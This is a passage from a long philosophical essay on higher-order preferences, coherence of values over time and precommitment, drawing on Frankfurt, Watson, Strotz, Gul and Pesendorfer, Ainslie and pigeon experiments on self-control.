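The student could try to settle his conflict by asking which of his two higher-order preferences he would rather have. Suppose he would rather be someone who wants discipline. This is a third-order preference, and it settles the matter if nothing opposes it. But he may suspect that he admires discipline only because his father did, and wish he didn't admire it. He then needs a fourth-order preference to settle the conflict between his third-order ones, and perhaps then a fifth-order one.

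If only a preference at the next level up can settle a conflict, this can go on forever, but people can form preferences at only so many levels. Even with three dishes to rank, the number of possible third-order rankings has 1,747 digits. Stanovich thinks three levels is a realistic limit for most people. So the student has to stop somewhere. If he stops at a level where he has no preference, his conflict remains. If he stops at a preference that nothing opposes, he has an answer, but we can still ask why this preference should have authority when the ones below it needed support.

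### Watson's objection

Frankfurt argued in 1971 that the regress of desires about desires ends when someone identifies decisively with a first-order desire, because this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no question about what they want at any level.

In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) called it arbitrary to stop at a particular level of desire, since refusing to go up another level doesn't explain why that one is special. He asked whether someone could be a wanton about their second-order desires, having several but not caring which one wins. He argued that a second-order volition is itself just a desire, so adding it to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders". If decisive commitment is what matters, people can commit directly to a course of action, which makes higher-order desires unnecessary.

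Watson thought the important difference was between wanting something and valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to hit his opponent in the face with his racket and see nothing good about doing so. On Watson's account, a person's values are roughly the principles and aims they would give, in a calm and honest moment, as their idea of a good life. He also thought people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, not which of their desires they want to act on. The teacher wants to act on her patience because she thinks explaining is better than snapping. Her higher-order preference results from this judgement and has no special authority of its own.

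Watson also compared humans with animals and with God. He assumed that animals are moved only by appetite and perhaps passion, while God, as traditionally conceived, acts only on his own judgement. Each has a single source of motivation, so what moves them can't conflict with what they value. Humans have both sources, which often disagree. If he is right, an ant never acts against its values because it has none. This is a much weaker kind of coherence than having values and always acting on them.

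This account doesn't solve the student's problem, because he may value both spontaneity and discipline. Watson accepted that a person can have more than one standpoint and that some conflicts between them may have no solution. He was inclined to think that if the split is severe enough, having more than one standpoint amounts to having none.

### Frankfurt's later answers

Frankfurt admitted that his first reply was obscure, but he denied that the point at which someone stops questioning a desire has to be arbitrary. Peeters (2016) explains in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt compared it to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill twice and gets £46 both times could add it up again, but has no reason to expect a different answer. In the same way, a person can stop questioning a desire when they find no conflict and don't expect more thought to reveal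 one. They then decide in favour of the desire, which makes it fully their own.

This is a good answer for the teacher, who has no doubts about wanting to be patient, but it doesn't help the student. He is like a diner who has added up a bill twice and got £46 once and £48 the other time. The diner could stop checking and pay £46, but that wouldn't make £46 the correct total.

In 1992 Frankfurt added that identifying with a desire means being satisfied with it, which he understood as having no tendency to change one's state of mind. Satisfaction is not a further desire, so it doesn't need a preference above it. Peeters objects that this condition is too weak and conflicts with Frankfurt's own view of persons as active. An exhausted man may have no tendency to change anything about himself. The same may be true of an ant, but Frankfurt excluded that case by requiring that satisfaction come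 from some awareness of one's own mind.

Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, proposed a different way for the regress to end. He argued that people can't help caring about certain things, such as their children or staying alive, and that their reasons for acting ultimately depend on what they care about. The regress then ends with a fact about the person, which they may have to discover and can't change just by deciding to. This seems more plausible than ending it with a decision. But a woman may be unable to stop caring about either her children or her research, and she can't work out from this alone which to put first.

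### An agent who is wholehearted by turns

Frankfurt called a person wholehearted if they have no unresolved conflict about which desires they want to act on. Scanlon notes that Frankfurt came to treat this as an ideal of psychological health, not just as part of an account of freedom and responsibility.

Suppose a lawyer loves her work from Monday to Thursday. She despises idleness, is glad that she does, and has no doubts at any level. By Friday she wants only to paint. She thinks her career is a waste of her life, and has no doubts about that either. Every Friday she writes to her clients that she is leaving, and every Monday she writes to win them back.

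A lawyer can be completely wholehearted on any given day and still be less coherent over a month than a colleague who always has mixed feelings about the law but goes to work every day and paints on Sundays. So having no conflict at one time is not enough to make someone's values coherent.

Frankfurt has a partial answer, because he distinguishes coherence at a time from coherence over time. Caring about something, in his sense, includes wanting to go on wanting it and being disposed to revive the desire if it fades. On Monday the lawyer wants to go on loving the law, and she would be sorry to know that she will stop by Friday. One could still say that she doesn't really care about either the law or painting, but only because her desires don't last. In that case, her coherence depends on how long her preferences last, and adding more levels of preference on Monday won't make her more coherent.

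Watson noticed a similar problem. A desire can temporarily affect a person's judgement, so that they think something is worthwhile only while they want it. He suggested that people would regret such judgements in a calm moment. The lawyer is calm on both Monday and Friday, though, so we can't use his test to decide which of her judgements to trust.

She would be much more coherent if she approved of the whole arrangement every day. She would then work from Monday to Thursday, paint from Friday to Sunday, and stop writing to her clients. She is incoherent because she keeps undoing her own work, not because she wants different things on different days.

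### Huckleberry Finn and the overworked accountant

Even a stable higher-order preference may be a poor guide to what someone values. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884), Huck helps Jim to escape from slavery. Huck's conscience troubles him, because he grew up among people who think helping a slave to escape is theft. He sets off in a canoe to report Jim, but when he meets two men looking for runaway slaves, he can't go through with it. He leads them to believe that the man on his raft is his father and has smallpox, so they stay away. Afterwards, he feels he has done wrong.

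Huck wanted to act on his conscience and acted on his loyalty to Jim instead. If higher-order preferences show who a person really is, the real Huck wanted to report Jim and gave in to a stray impulse. Many readers think his loyalty shows more of his character. *Praise, blame and the whole self* (Arpaly and Schroeder 1999) calls cases like Huck's inverse akrasia. Akrasia means acting against one's better judgement, and in the inverse case the person does the right thing by acting against a mistaken judgement.

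Arpaly and Schroeder propose that praise and blame depend on how well the beliefs and desires behind an action fit into the person's whole personality. A desire fits well if it is deep and doesn't conflict with other deep beliefs and desires, whether or not it is a desire about other desires. According to Metapsychology's review of Arpaly's later book *Unprincipled Virtue*, she thinks it can even be rational to act against one's best judgement. This seems right when the judgement rests on ignorance or bias.

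Huck is also a difficult case for Watson, although Watson allowed that a person's conscience may not express their values. His example is someone whose upbringing still makes them recoil from divorce, even though they no longer see any reason to stay married. Unlike that person, Huck still believes what he learned as a child. If he calmly stated his principles, he would probably condemn what he did for Jim.

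Philosophers disagree about whether Huck fits this description. Clarke (2020) argues in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* that a careful reading of the novel, especially its final part, doesn't support the lessons that Arpaly and Jonathan Bennett drew from it. *Neoptolemus and Huck Finn Reconsidered* explains Huck's behaviour as a moral incapacity, meaning that his sense of who he is leaves him without the motivation to report Jim. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* recommends that those who judge people by the values and cares revealed in their actions should stop searching for a true self. The case against trusting higher-order preferences doesn't depend on Twain's text, because it requires only that some people's judgement fits the rest of their personality less well than the impulse they condemn, and such people surely exist.

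Huck could become more coherent by reporting Jim or by deciding that slavery is wrong, and coherence alone gives him no reason to choose one over the other. *It's Easy Being Free* makes a related point about Frankfurt's theory of free will. Someone whose desires conflict with their second-order volitions can change the volitions instead, and people readily change how they see themselves. An unwilling addict would become more coherent if he decided he was happy to be an addict.

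A strict higher-order preference can also harm the person who has it. Frankfurt distinguishes giving a desire low priority from giving it no place at all among one's priorities, as a father would with a sudden impulse to kill his son. Suppose an accountant values an evening's work at 5, and a night off at 1 after one evening of work, 2 after two, and so on. If rest has a place in his priorities, he takes a night off after six evenings, when it is worth 6. If he thinks wanting to rest is shameful and gives it no weight, he works every evening until he collapses. His conduct is very regular, but it ruins the health his work depends on.

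Something similar may have happened to the Rat Man, a patient of Sigmund Freud's who both loved and hated his father. Peeters describes the philosopher David Velleman's argument that the patient became ill because he tried to separate himself from the hatred, which is roughly what Frankfurt recommends. Frankfurt replied that repression hides a desire from the person who has it, while rejecting a desire doesn't. The distinction is fair, but it wouldn't help the accountant, who knows that he is tired.

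### Whether people have stable higher-order preferences

So far we have assumed that people have higher-order preferences to consult. In the debate about whether humans are agents, one participant doubted that these preferences have much effect. The participant thought that when people notice a tension between two of their values and can't ignore it or explain it away, they mostly settle it by feeling and social influence. For example, someone who worries about global warming but dislikes nuclear power may adopt whichever view their friends hold. The same participant thought most people have no more than two levels of preference. Another disagreed based on their own introspection, but neither offered any data.

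A 2012 experiment by Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg gives the doubt some support. They asked 160 people how strongly they agreed with various moral statements, then used a trick questionnaire to reverse the meaning of two of them. When people discussed their answers, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and about half argued at least once for the opposite of what they had first marked. If people can't keep track of their moral principles for a few minutes, they may not have stable preferences about which desires to act on either. But agreeing with a general statement is different from wanting to change oneself, and people may remember a wish to change much better because they have struggled with it for years.

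Some higher-order preferences are at least common and lasting across a population. In both 2015 and 2022, about two thirds of adult smokers in American surveys said they wanted to quit. The surveys didn't follow the same smokers, so they can't show how stable any one person's wish is. People probably have the clearest higher-order preferences about familiar temptations, while the man who wants one more year may never have had a reason to form one.

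### Whether a preference for consistency is a reason to seek it

Some people want consistency in their values for its own sake. This is also a higher-order preference, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that it is strong enough to end the conflicts among the others. He asks why someone who doesn't believe in objective moral truths should bother to make their values systematic, and finds a mere preference for consistency a weak answer.

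One of his examples has three claims that many people accept: it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, it is fine to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and there is no morally important difference between the two cases. The claims can't all be true. But if consistency is just one more thing a person cares about, they have to weigh it against children's lives and their own comfort, and it is hard to see why such an abstract preference should win. Watson's objection applies here too, since a wish for consistency is one more desire. That wish also doesn't settle which claim to give up.

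Carlsmith separates this from literal contradiction, which nobody can choose to live with. A man can't both buy the suit and not buy it, however little he cares about consistency. Cyclic preferences are different, because someone can act on each of them when the choice comes up. They can lead to a contradiction, though, as he shows with fruit. Suppose a woman prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes, and grapes to apples. She can choose between two bets on a coin:

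| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | apples | pears |
| Bet 2 | oranges | grapes |

Bet 1 gives her a fruit she likes better whichever way the coin lands, so she should prefer it. Swapping the results of bet 2, so that heads gives grapes and tails gives oranges, doesn't change her chance of getting each fruit, but bet 2 now gives her the better fruit either way. If she cares only about those chances, she has to prefer each bet to the other, which is impossible. She must give up one of her preferences or the principle that only the chances matter.

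Her preferences can't guide her choice between the bets, which gives her a better reason to change than a taste for tidiness. But changing still means going against something she prefers, as it did for the cyclist. Carlsmith warns against picturing each preference as a small agent that would gain from a compromise. A preference for apples over oranges applies only to that choice and isn't a desire for as many apples as possible.

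### How an observer could tell whether reflection helps

Adding a level reduces conflict if the new preference is stable, takes one side in an existing conflict, and actually influences what the person does. It adds conflict if it opposes another preference at the same level and both affect behaviour. To see the difference, a researcher could follow two students who often have to choose between revising and going out. Before they begin to reflect, each revises on about half of their Saturdays. Afterwards, one has settled on discipline, while the other wants to be both disciplined and spontaneous. With invented numbers, their next twenty Saturdays might look like this:

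| | Settled student | Conflicted student |
|---|---|---|
| Said on Friday that he wanted to revise | 19 | 10 |
| Revised on Saturday | 17 | 10 |
| Changed plans halfway through the day | 1 | 9 |

The conflicted student studies on as many Saturdays as he did before he began to reflect, so counting those Saturdays wouldn't show that reflection had affected him. How often he changes his plans is a better measure. If he used to change them on two Saturdays in twenty and now does so on nine, reflection has made him less coherent, as the comparison with the ant suggests.

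The researcher would need other checks for the other cases. The lawyer gives a firm answer whenever anyone asks, so the researcher has to ask her on different days. The researcher could test whether the man who wants one more year has any higher-order preference by seeing whether his answer depends on who asks him and how. The accountant would pass all these tests, because he always gives the same answer and acts on it. The researcher would have to make working progressively worse for him and see whether he ever stops to find out what is wrong in his case.

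## What a precommitment shows about the agent who makes it

Some people deliberately make it harder to abandon their plans. A student who expects the seaside to tempt him on Saturday could give his train pass to a neighbour on Friday night and tell her to keep it until Sunday. In the LessWrong dialogue, the human used acts like this as evidence that people can put one aim above many passing desires, but such acts could equally be evidence that a person's desires conflict.

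### Ulysses at the mast

In book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses about the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He blocks his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, so that he can listen without being able to steer towards the singing. When he hears the song, he signals them to untie him, and they tighten the ropes, as he had told them to.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The answer depends partly on whether the song changes what he believes or what he wants. It may deceive him, since Homer's Sirens promise that he will sail home a wiser man. In that case he wants to live and get home throughout, and only his beliefs are temporarily wrong. A woman who gives a friend her car keys before she starts drinking may be in the same position, because she expects her judgement to get worse but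 not her values to change. But if the song changes what Ulysses wants most, his values conflict, because he ranks life above the song before he hears it and reverses that ranking while he listens.

Only the second case counts as impulsiveness in behavioural economics. In *“Eyes open” self-control*, Ainslie describes an impulsive person as one who temporarily prefers an option that is worse by their usual standards, without having learned anything new about it.

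The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of self-binding in his 1979 book *Ulysses and the Sirens*. Elster later recalled that the title essay also used examples from animals. He thought Ulysses was imperfectly rational. A perfectly rational man wouldn't need to be tied to the mast, but Ulysses found an indirect way to do what such a man would do directly, so he wasn't at the mercy of his desires.

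### How a preference reverses as time passes

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956) begins with Ulysses' order to his crew. Strotz, an economist, concluded that people who make the best possible plan for their spending usually won't keep to it, even if everything turns out as they expected.

Strotz's explanation depends on why people give future pleasures less weight. He might care about drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, which stays true as the date approaches. But he might also give the champagne less weight because it is months away, and that reason weakens every day.

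A common way to describe the effect of distance is to divide the amount of a reward by one plus the delay:

value = amount / (1 + delay in days)

Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting. (The general formula, which Zentall (2021), in *Basic Behavioral Processes Involved in Procrastination*, sets out, multiplies the delay by a number that is larger for more impatient agents.) Suppose a man can have either £50 on day 10 or £100 on day 13. The values he gives them change as follows:

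| Today | £50 on day 10 | £100 on day 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 50/11 = 4.5 | 100/14 = 7.1 |
| Day 5 | 50/6 = 8.3 | 100/9 = 11.1 |
| Day 8 | 50/3 = 16.7 | 100/6 = 16.7 |
| Day 9 | 50/2 = 25 | 100/5 = 20 |
| Day 10 | 50/1 = 50 | 100/4 = 25 |

He prefers the £100 until day 8, two days before he could have the £50, and then his preference reverses. This happens because the three extra days matter much more when the £50 is close. On day 0 they change the number he divides by from 11 to 14, but on day 10 they change it from 1 to 4.

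His preference doesn't flip if he discounts exponentially, which means that each day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same percentage. If each day of delay multiplies the value by d, the £100 is always worth 2 × d³ times as much to him as the £50, because it comes three days later. If d is 0.9, the £100 is worth 1.46 times as much on every day until day 10, so he always prefers to wait. If d is 0.75, it is worth 0.84 times as much, so he never does. Strotz proved that when a reward's weight depends on how far away it is, only discounting at a constant rate guarantees that people will keep to their plans. Zentall notes that exponential discounting could still produce a flip if the agent had two rates and discounted the smaller reward faster than the larger one.

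### Why binding is a symptom and only a partial cure

If the man with the hyperbolic values can see on day 0 that he will take the £50, he has a reason to make that impossible. An offer of £64 on day 13 that he couldn't exchange for anything else is worth 64/14 = 4.6 to him on day 0, slightly more than the day-0 value of the £50 he would otherwise take. So he would give up as much as £36 of the £100 to have somebody stop him from taking the £50.

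An exponential discounter would give up nothing to restrict his later choices, because he expects to still agree with his plan. On Strotz's model, giving something up to bind oneself is therefore a sign of inconsistent preferences and some foresight. People who don't foresee their reversals, whom Strotz called spendthrifts, keep making plans that they later drop.

Binding makes the man's conduct fit his day 0 preferences, but it doesn't remove the conflict. On day 10 he still wants the £50, just as Ulysses still wants to get out of the ropes. It also isn't obvious that the earlier preference should win. Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals". On that view, a bond lets one of them get what he wants by overruling another.

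He did suggest whom to trust, though. He trusted people's decisions about dividing their money among future dates, as long as none of those dates was close. By this test the shipmates should obey the Ulysses who gave his orders before he came within earshot. This is plausible, but it assumes that being close to something distorts a person's judgement and doesn't just let him see how good it is.

An agent that never binds itself may have consistent preferences, but there are several other explanations. Strotz was surprised that people didn't bind themselves more often. He thought the main reason was that they don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they like to keep their options open. Others may be spendthrifts who don't see the need. Still others use what he called consistent planning, choosing the best plan they will actually carry out. If the man can't bind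 himself, he can budget as if only £50 were coming. He will then never break a plan, even though his preferences reverse. So the fact that an ant never binds itself is no evidence that its preferences are consistent over time.

Binding can also be hard to recognise. The economist Alfred Marshall noticed poor people buying coal and alcohol in small amounts when a larger stock would have been cheaper, and Ainslie cites this as a way of guarding against their own impulses. But somebody with very little money might buy coal by the bucket because she can't afford a sack. Strotz's own salary is a clearer example. He took it in twelve monthly payments when he could have had it in nine and earned interest on the difference.

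A reversal doesn't have to come from short-sightedness. Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*, argue that a properly forward-looking person considers their overall well-being in every future period, not just their pleasures, and that such a person is necessarily inconsistent over time. Suppose, with invented weights, that a woman's well-being on any day is that day's pleasure, plus half of her well-being the next day and a quarter of her well-being the day after that. To keep the sums short, assume she looks no further than Wednesday.

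On Monday she gives Tuesday's pleasure a weight of a half. Wednesday's pleasure also gets a half: a quarter because it affects her well-being on Tuesday, and a quarter because she cares about Wednesday directly. She therefore prefers 15 units of pleasure on Wednesday to 10 on Tuesday. But on Tuesday, Wednesday's pleasure has half the weight of Tuesday's, so the 15 units are worth 7.5 and she prefers the 10.

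If she had cared directly only about her well-being on the following day, she would have discounted at a constant rate and never reversed her preference. Someone could object that she is counting Wednesday twice. But if Galperti and Strulovici are right that a forward-looking agent should do this, a simple creature may be more consistent over time just because it doesn't look as far ahead.

### Binding oneself without a change of preference

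Before day 8, Strotz's man wants to wait, and afterwards he wants the £50. He never has to control himself by holding back a desire in order to do what he thinks best. In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) considered self-control the heart of the problem and complained that economists had written about inconsistency and precommitment without dealing with it directly.

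Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, put self-control into the model and reached a surprising result. Someone can want to bind herself even if her preferences never change. They consider a person who decides in the morning where to have lunch and then decides at lunchtime what to eat. In the morning she is choosing between menus. Each dish has two numbers: u is how good she thinks it is when it is the only thing available, and v is how tempting it is. The value of a menu A is

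U(A) = max(u + v) − max(v)

where each maximum is taken over the dishes on the menu. She eats the dish with the highest u + v, and then loses the v of the most tempting dish. If she eats the most tempting dish, the two v's cancel and she is left with its u. If she eats something else, she pays a cost for resisting, equal to the difference in temptation.

For example, a salad might have u = 4 and v = 0, and a cake u = 1 and v = 2:

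| Menu | max(u + v) | max(v) | Value | She eats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 4 | 0 | 4 | salad |
| Salad and cake | 4 | 2 | 2 | salad |
| Cake only | 3 | 2 | 1 | cake |

When the menu has both salad and cake, she eats the salad, as she expected to. But resisting the cake takes effort, so she would give up as much as 2 units of value to go to a restaurant that doesn't serve it. Strotz's man gives something up to change what he will do, but she would eat the salad at either restaurant and only wants to avoid the effort. Her preferences stay the same all day, and one set of numbers explains all her choices between menus.

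Gul and Pesendorfer treat salad beside a cake as a different outcome from salad alone. This may look like the trick that made the cyclist consistent by counting the green bicycle as several outcomes. But here, if the agent pays to remove a cake she wouldn't have eaten, that is separate evidence that she notices the difference and cares about it.

One can still doubt that she is completely coherent, since u ranks the salad first and v ranks the cake first. In Watson's terms, she values the salad and wants the cake. Gul and Pesendorfer treat this conflict as a burden on her, like the noise for someone who works near a building site. As with the unwilling addict, it counts as incoherence only if one looks beyond her choices.

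Their formula also fits only some kinds of temptation. It requires Set Betweenness, the rule that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, a menu combining them is no better than A and no worse than B. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009), by Eddie Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, argues that this rules out plausible cases. A dieter might tolerate a menu of salad and cake, or one of salad and crisps, but find salad, cake and crisps worse than either because there are two things to resist. Gul and Pesendorfer had already acknowledged that temptations might add up in this way, but left such cases out to keep the model simple. This dieter breaks their rule, but she could still rank all her menus without a cycle, so she isn't inconsistent in the ordinary sense.

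### Which further choices would tell the two agents apart

A woman who books a table at a restaurant with no cake might be like Strotz's man or like Gul and Pesendorfer's diner. To find out, one would need to know what she does when there is cake. Suppose first that cake is more tempting, with v = 5. The menu with both dishes is then worth max(4, 6) − 5 = 1, and she eats the cake. Compare her with someone whose preferences reverse, who ranks salad above cake in the morning and cake above salad at lunchtime:

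| | Resists temptation (v = 2) | Gives in to temptation (v = 5) | Changes preference by lunchtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of salad only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Value of salad and cake | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Value of cake only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eats when both are available | salad | cake | cake |

The last two columns are the same. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that when an agent can't resist temptation at all, their model and Strotz's have the same testable consequences. But removing the cake clearly makes her better off in their model, while in Strotz's it helps her morning self and harms her lunchtime self, so there is no clear answer. If someone always gives in, then, no experiment on her choices can settle whether her values are coherent.

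A researcher could test the woman who resists, however, by letting her choose between the two dishes several times and then asking what she would pay to have the cake removed. If she always eats the salad and would still pay, her behaviour fits Gul and Pesendorfer's model but not the simplest version of Strotz's, in which removing an option is worthless unless it changes what the agent does. *Temptation and Self Control* lists a laboratory experiment by Séverine Toussaert designed to measure how many people show this pattern when the temptation is curiosity.

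Even this test needs care, because she may not be sure she will resist. Someone whose preferences reverse and who expects to eat the cake one time in ten loses 3 units each time she eats it, so she would pay up to 0.3 units to prevent it. The woman who always resists would pay up to 2 units. The researcher therefore has to compare how much she pays with how often she gives in, not just observe that she pays.

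Another test would be to offer the cake again at lunchtime, after she has committed to the salad. The woman who resists would turn it down, but someone whose preferences have reversed would pay to get it. Ulysses struggled against the ropes and asked his crew to untie him, so he is more like Strotz's man or somebody who gives in.

Watching for a preference reversal would be of limited use, because an agent with consistent preferences might show one too. In later work, Gul and Pesendorfer try to explain the reversals seen in experiments with people this way. They propose that an immediate reward is tempting in a way that a distant one isn't. For example, let the larger, later reward have u = 7 and the smaller, earlier one u = 5. When both are far off, neither is tempting, and the agent chooses the larger. When the smaller one is available at once, it may also have a temptation value of v =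 4, which brings its total to 9, so she takes it. Her u for each reward is the same as before, but waiting is now harder because the smaller one tempts her.

### Binding oneself without reflecting

An agent may be able to bind itself without reflection, or any view of itself at all, although the agents discussed so far have all foreseen what they would do. In *A reinforcement learning model of precommitment in decision making*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2010) simulated an agent made of many simple units. Each unit learns from experience how much reward usually follows each situation, and discounts future reward exponentially at its own rate. The higher an option's average value across the units, the more likely the agent is to choose it.

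No single unit ever reverses its preference, but the average can. Two units are enough to show how. Let one multiply a reward's value by 0.5 for each day of delay and the other by 0.9, and offer them the same £50 on day 10 and £100 on day 13:

| | £50 on day 10 | £100 on day 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0, impatient unit | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Day 0, patient unit | 17.4 | 25.4 |
| **Day 0, average** | **8.7** | **12.7** |
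| Day 10, impatient unit | 50 | 12.5 |
| Day 10, patient unit | 50 | 72.9 |
| **Day 10, average** | **50** | **42.7** |

The impatient unit always ranks the £50 higher and the patient unit always ranks the £100 higher. On day 0, both rewards are worth almost nothing to the impatient unit, so it hardly affects the average. By day 10, it favours the £50 strongly enough to make the average higher for the £50.

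In the main simulation, an agent with 1,000 units chose between a reward of 10 after one time step and a reward of 50 after fifty steps. It chose the smaller reward about 5.2 times as often as the larger one. When it could remove the smaller reward from the choice a hundred steps in advance, it did so about 2.3 times as often as it kept the choice open. Yet every unit that preferred the smaller reward also preferred to keep the choice open, so no unit favored removing it as a guard against its own later preference.

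The agent has some information about itself, because the value it has learned for keeping the choice open reflects its habit of taking the small reward. But it has no opinion about whether the habit is good, and it doesn't imagine the future or make a plan. A wanton, Frankfurt's term for an agent that doesn't care which of its desires it acts on, could therefore precommit too.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish also tested three other models of hyperbolic discounting and found that none could precommit. *Discounting of reward sequences* disputes this for one of them, reporting unpublished simulations in which it could precommit after a small adjustment. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* adds that inconsistency over time can arise even if two brain systems discount at the same rate. For example, the sight of a biscuit tin may trigger a habit that a more deliberate system didn't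 take into account. These objections weaken the case for many discount rates, but they don't show that precommitment requires reflection, because an agent can have a habit or a learned value without examining it.

How often an agent binds itself is also a poor measure of its coherence. When Kurth-Nelson and Redish cut the number of units in their model from 1,000 to 100, the agent stopped precommitting, although its discounting looked almost the same. It started again when they made the single most patient unit slightly more patient. The model also predicts that more impatient agents will be more likely to bind themselves when the choice is still far away, so an agent that binds itself often may have more impatience to guard against.

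Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, say it is unknown how far precommitment depends on insight. Their earlier paper suggests ways to find out. If precommitment is a learned habit, an agent should need to experience the consequences several times before precommitting, and concentrating on another task should make little difference. If it comes from thinking ahead, the agent could precommit in a new situation, but the other task should interfere. The two explanations also predict that different parts of the brain will be involved.

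Ulysses was clearly thinking ahead when he had himself tied to the mast, because he had never heard the Sirens and had only Circe's warning to go on. Pigeons have also learned to remove a tempting option, but only after long training, so their choices are much weaker evidence of foresight.

### Keeping a resolution without binding oneself

Ulysses could have left himself untied and decided not to steer towards the Sirens. Elster wouldn't count that decision as a bond, because he required a bond to work through something in the outside world, such as a rope. Several writers have tried to explain how a person could still stick to such a decision.

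The psychiatrist George Ainslie, whose work on impulsiveness is discussed above, argues that people treat a single choice as a precedent. Suppose the man's smaller reward is £30 instead of £50, and he faces the same choice every ten days. On day 10 he would take the £30, because it is worth 30 to him and the £100 is worth only 25. But suppose he expects to repeat whatever he does now the next two times. Taking the smaller reward each time is then worth 30 + 30/11 + 30/21 = 34.2, while waiting each time is worth 25 + 100/14 + 100/24 = 36.3. He therefore waits, although he discounts exactly as before. In the same way, a smoker might say yes to "Do I want this cigarette?" and no to "Do I want to be smoking cigarettes?"

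Ainslie describes this as bargaining between a person's successive selves. The man has a reason to wait on day 10 only if he expects to wait on days 20 and 30 as well, and taking the £30 now would weaken that expectation. The arrangement is weak because he can always find a reason why today doesn't count. If it is his birthday, for example, he can take the £30 and still expect to wait next time.

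The philosopher Edward McClennen went further in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), arguing that an agent can be resolute. A resolute agent adopts the best plan and carries it out because it is the plan, even if it would have chosen differently at that point without one. A resolute man gets the whole £100, while a man who pays to bind himself may give up £36 of it, so the resolute man does better by the standards both men held on day 0.

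The obvious objection is that on day 10 the man prefers the £50, and it is unclear why he should give it up for a past decision he no longer agrees with. McClennen's answer is that the plan is part of the situation in which the man chooses, so he can reasonably rank taking the £50 lower when it would mean abandoning a plan. If he does rank it lower, his preference hasn't reversed. But if he still prefers the £50 after taking the plan into account, it is hard to see what would make him wait.

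Richard Holton, another philosopher, thinks the important thing is not to reopen the question. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), he describes resolutions as intentions people form to resist desires they expect to have later. He points out that temptation often changes people's judgement as well as their desires, so someone who reconsiders while tempted may sincerely conclude that giving in is best. On day 10, the man will find the £50 more attractive if he compares the two rewards again. He will do better if he remembers that he has already decided and thinks about something else.

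If Holton is right, people sometimes act more consistently by reflecting less. With a good resolution, they can still reconsider when something important changes. A man who has resolved to wait for £100 can take £50 now if he learns that the payer is about to go bankrupt, but he can't if he has already signed the £50 away.

Binding and resolve therefore give an observer different kinds of evidence. Somebody who binds himself doesn't fully trust his resolve, or finds it too tiring to rely on. Keeping a resolution takes more self-control, but that control is harder to see. If somebody waits for the £100 without binding himself, an observer can't tell whether he resisted the £50 or never wanted it.

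### What a public promise adds

People also bind themselves by telling others what they are going to do. Strotz gives the example of someone who asks a friend to give him a good kick if he fails to do something. Kurth-Nelson and Redish mention a website, stickK, that charges a user's credit card and sends the money to a recipient such as a charity if a trusted third party reports that the user has missed a goal.

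A promise like this leaves the tempting option open but adds a penalty for taking it. On day 10, the man values the £50 at 50 and waiting at 25. If breaking a public promise would immediately cause him embarrassment that he weighs at 30, taking the £50 is worth only 20, so he waits. He may be waiting just because he hates being embarrassed, not because he has come to care more about the £100. Almost anyone, and many animals, will resist a desire if the penalty is large enough, so a kept promise is weak evidence of what the person valued before making it.

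We can learn more from the size and timing of the penalty. A penalty below 25 won't make him wait. If the embarrassment counts for only 10, he will take the money and be embarrassed as well, so he would have been better off saying nothing. A penalty that arrives a week later has to be more than 200, because on day 10 he divides it by 8. A man who chooses a small or distant penalty either doesn't know himself very well or doesn't much want the promise to work.

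A person may also make a precommitment for the admiration it brings. Friends often admire people who announce that they are going to run a marathon, months before the race takes place. The announcement brings pleasure now in exchange for effort later, as we would expect from somebody who gives too much weight to the present.

People can also make public commitments to influence others. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling showed that giving up options can strengthen a bargaining position. A woman selling her house might sign a contract that requires her to pay her brother £20,000 if she accepts less than £300,000, and show it to a buyer. She does this to change what the buyer offers, so her own preferences may be consistent.

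Private precommitments are better evidence of what a person wanted beforehand than public ones, though the human in the dialogue thought public ones were especially clear evidence. Everyone can see a public promise, but the audience also gives the person reasons to make it and keep it. A woman who puts the same amount of money at risk without telling her friends gets no admiration for committing and loses only the money if she fails, so an observer at least knows how large an incentive she thought she needed.

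## Experiments on precommitment and self-control in animals and people

Psychologists first produced precommitment in the laboratory with pigeons. Later experiments tested whether people do better by restricting their future choices than by relying on willpower, and whether they choose such restrictions when doing so might cost them money.

### Pigeons that remove a tempting option

In *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control*, Rachlin and Green (1972) first let pigeons choose between two seconds of immediate access to grain and four seconds of access after a four-second wait. The pigeons always took the smaller, immediate reward.

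Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two options, each followed by a set wait. After the wait, one option led to the same choice as before, and the other led only to the larger, delayed reward. When the wait was short, the pigeons picked the option that kept both rewards available and then took the smaller one. When it was long, they picked the option that led only to the larger one. Zentall describes a version in which the earlier choice came ten seconds before the later one.

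Hyperbolic discounting predicts this change. Suppose a pigeon values a reward at the seconds of grain divided by one plus the seconds of delay. When the small reward is immediate, it is worth 2/1 = 2 and the large one is worth 4/5 = 0.8. Ten seconds earlier, they are worth 2/11 = 0.18 and 4/15 = 0.27, so the pigeon prefers the large reward. The two are worth the same when the small reward is three seconds away.

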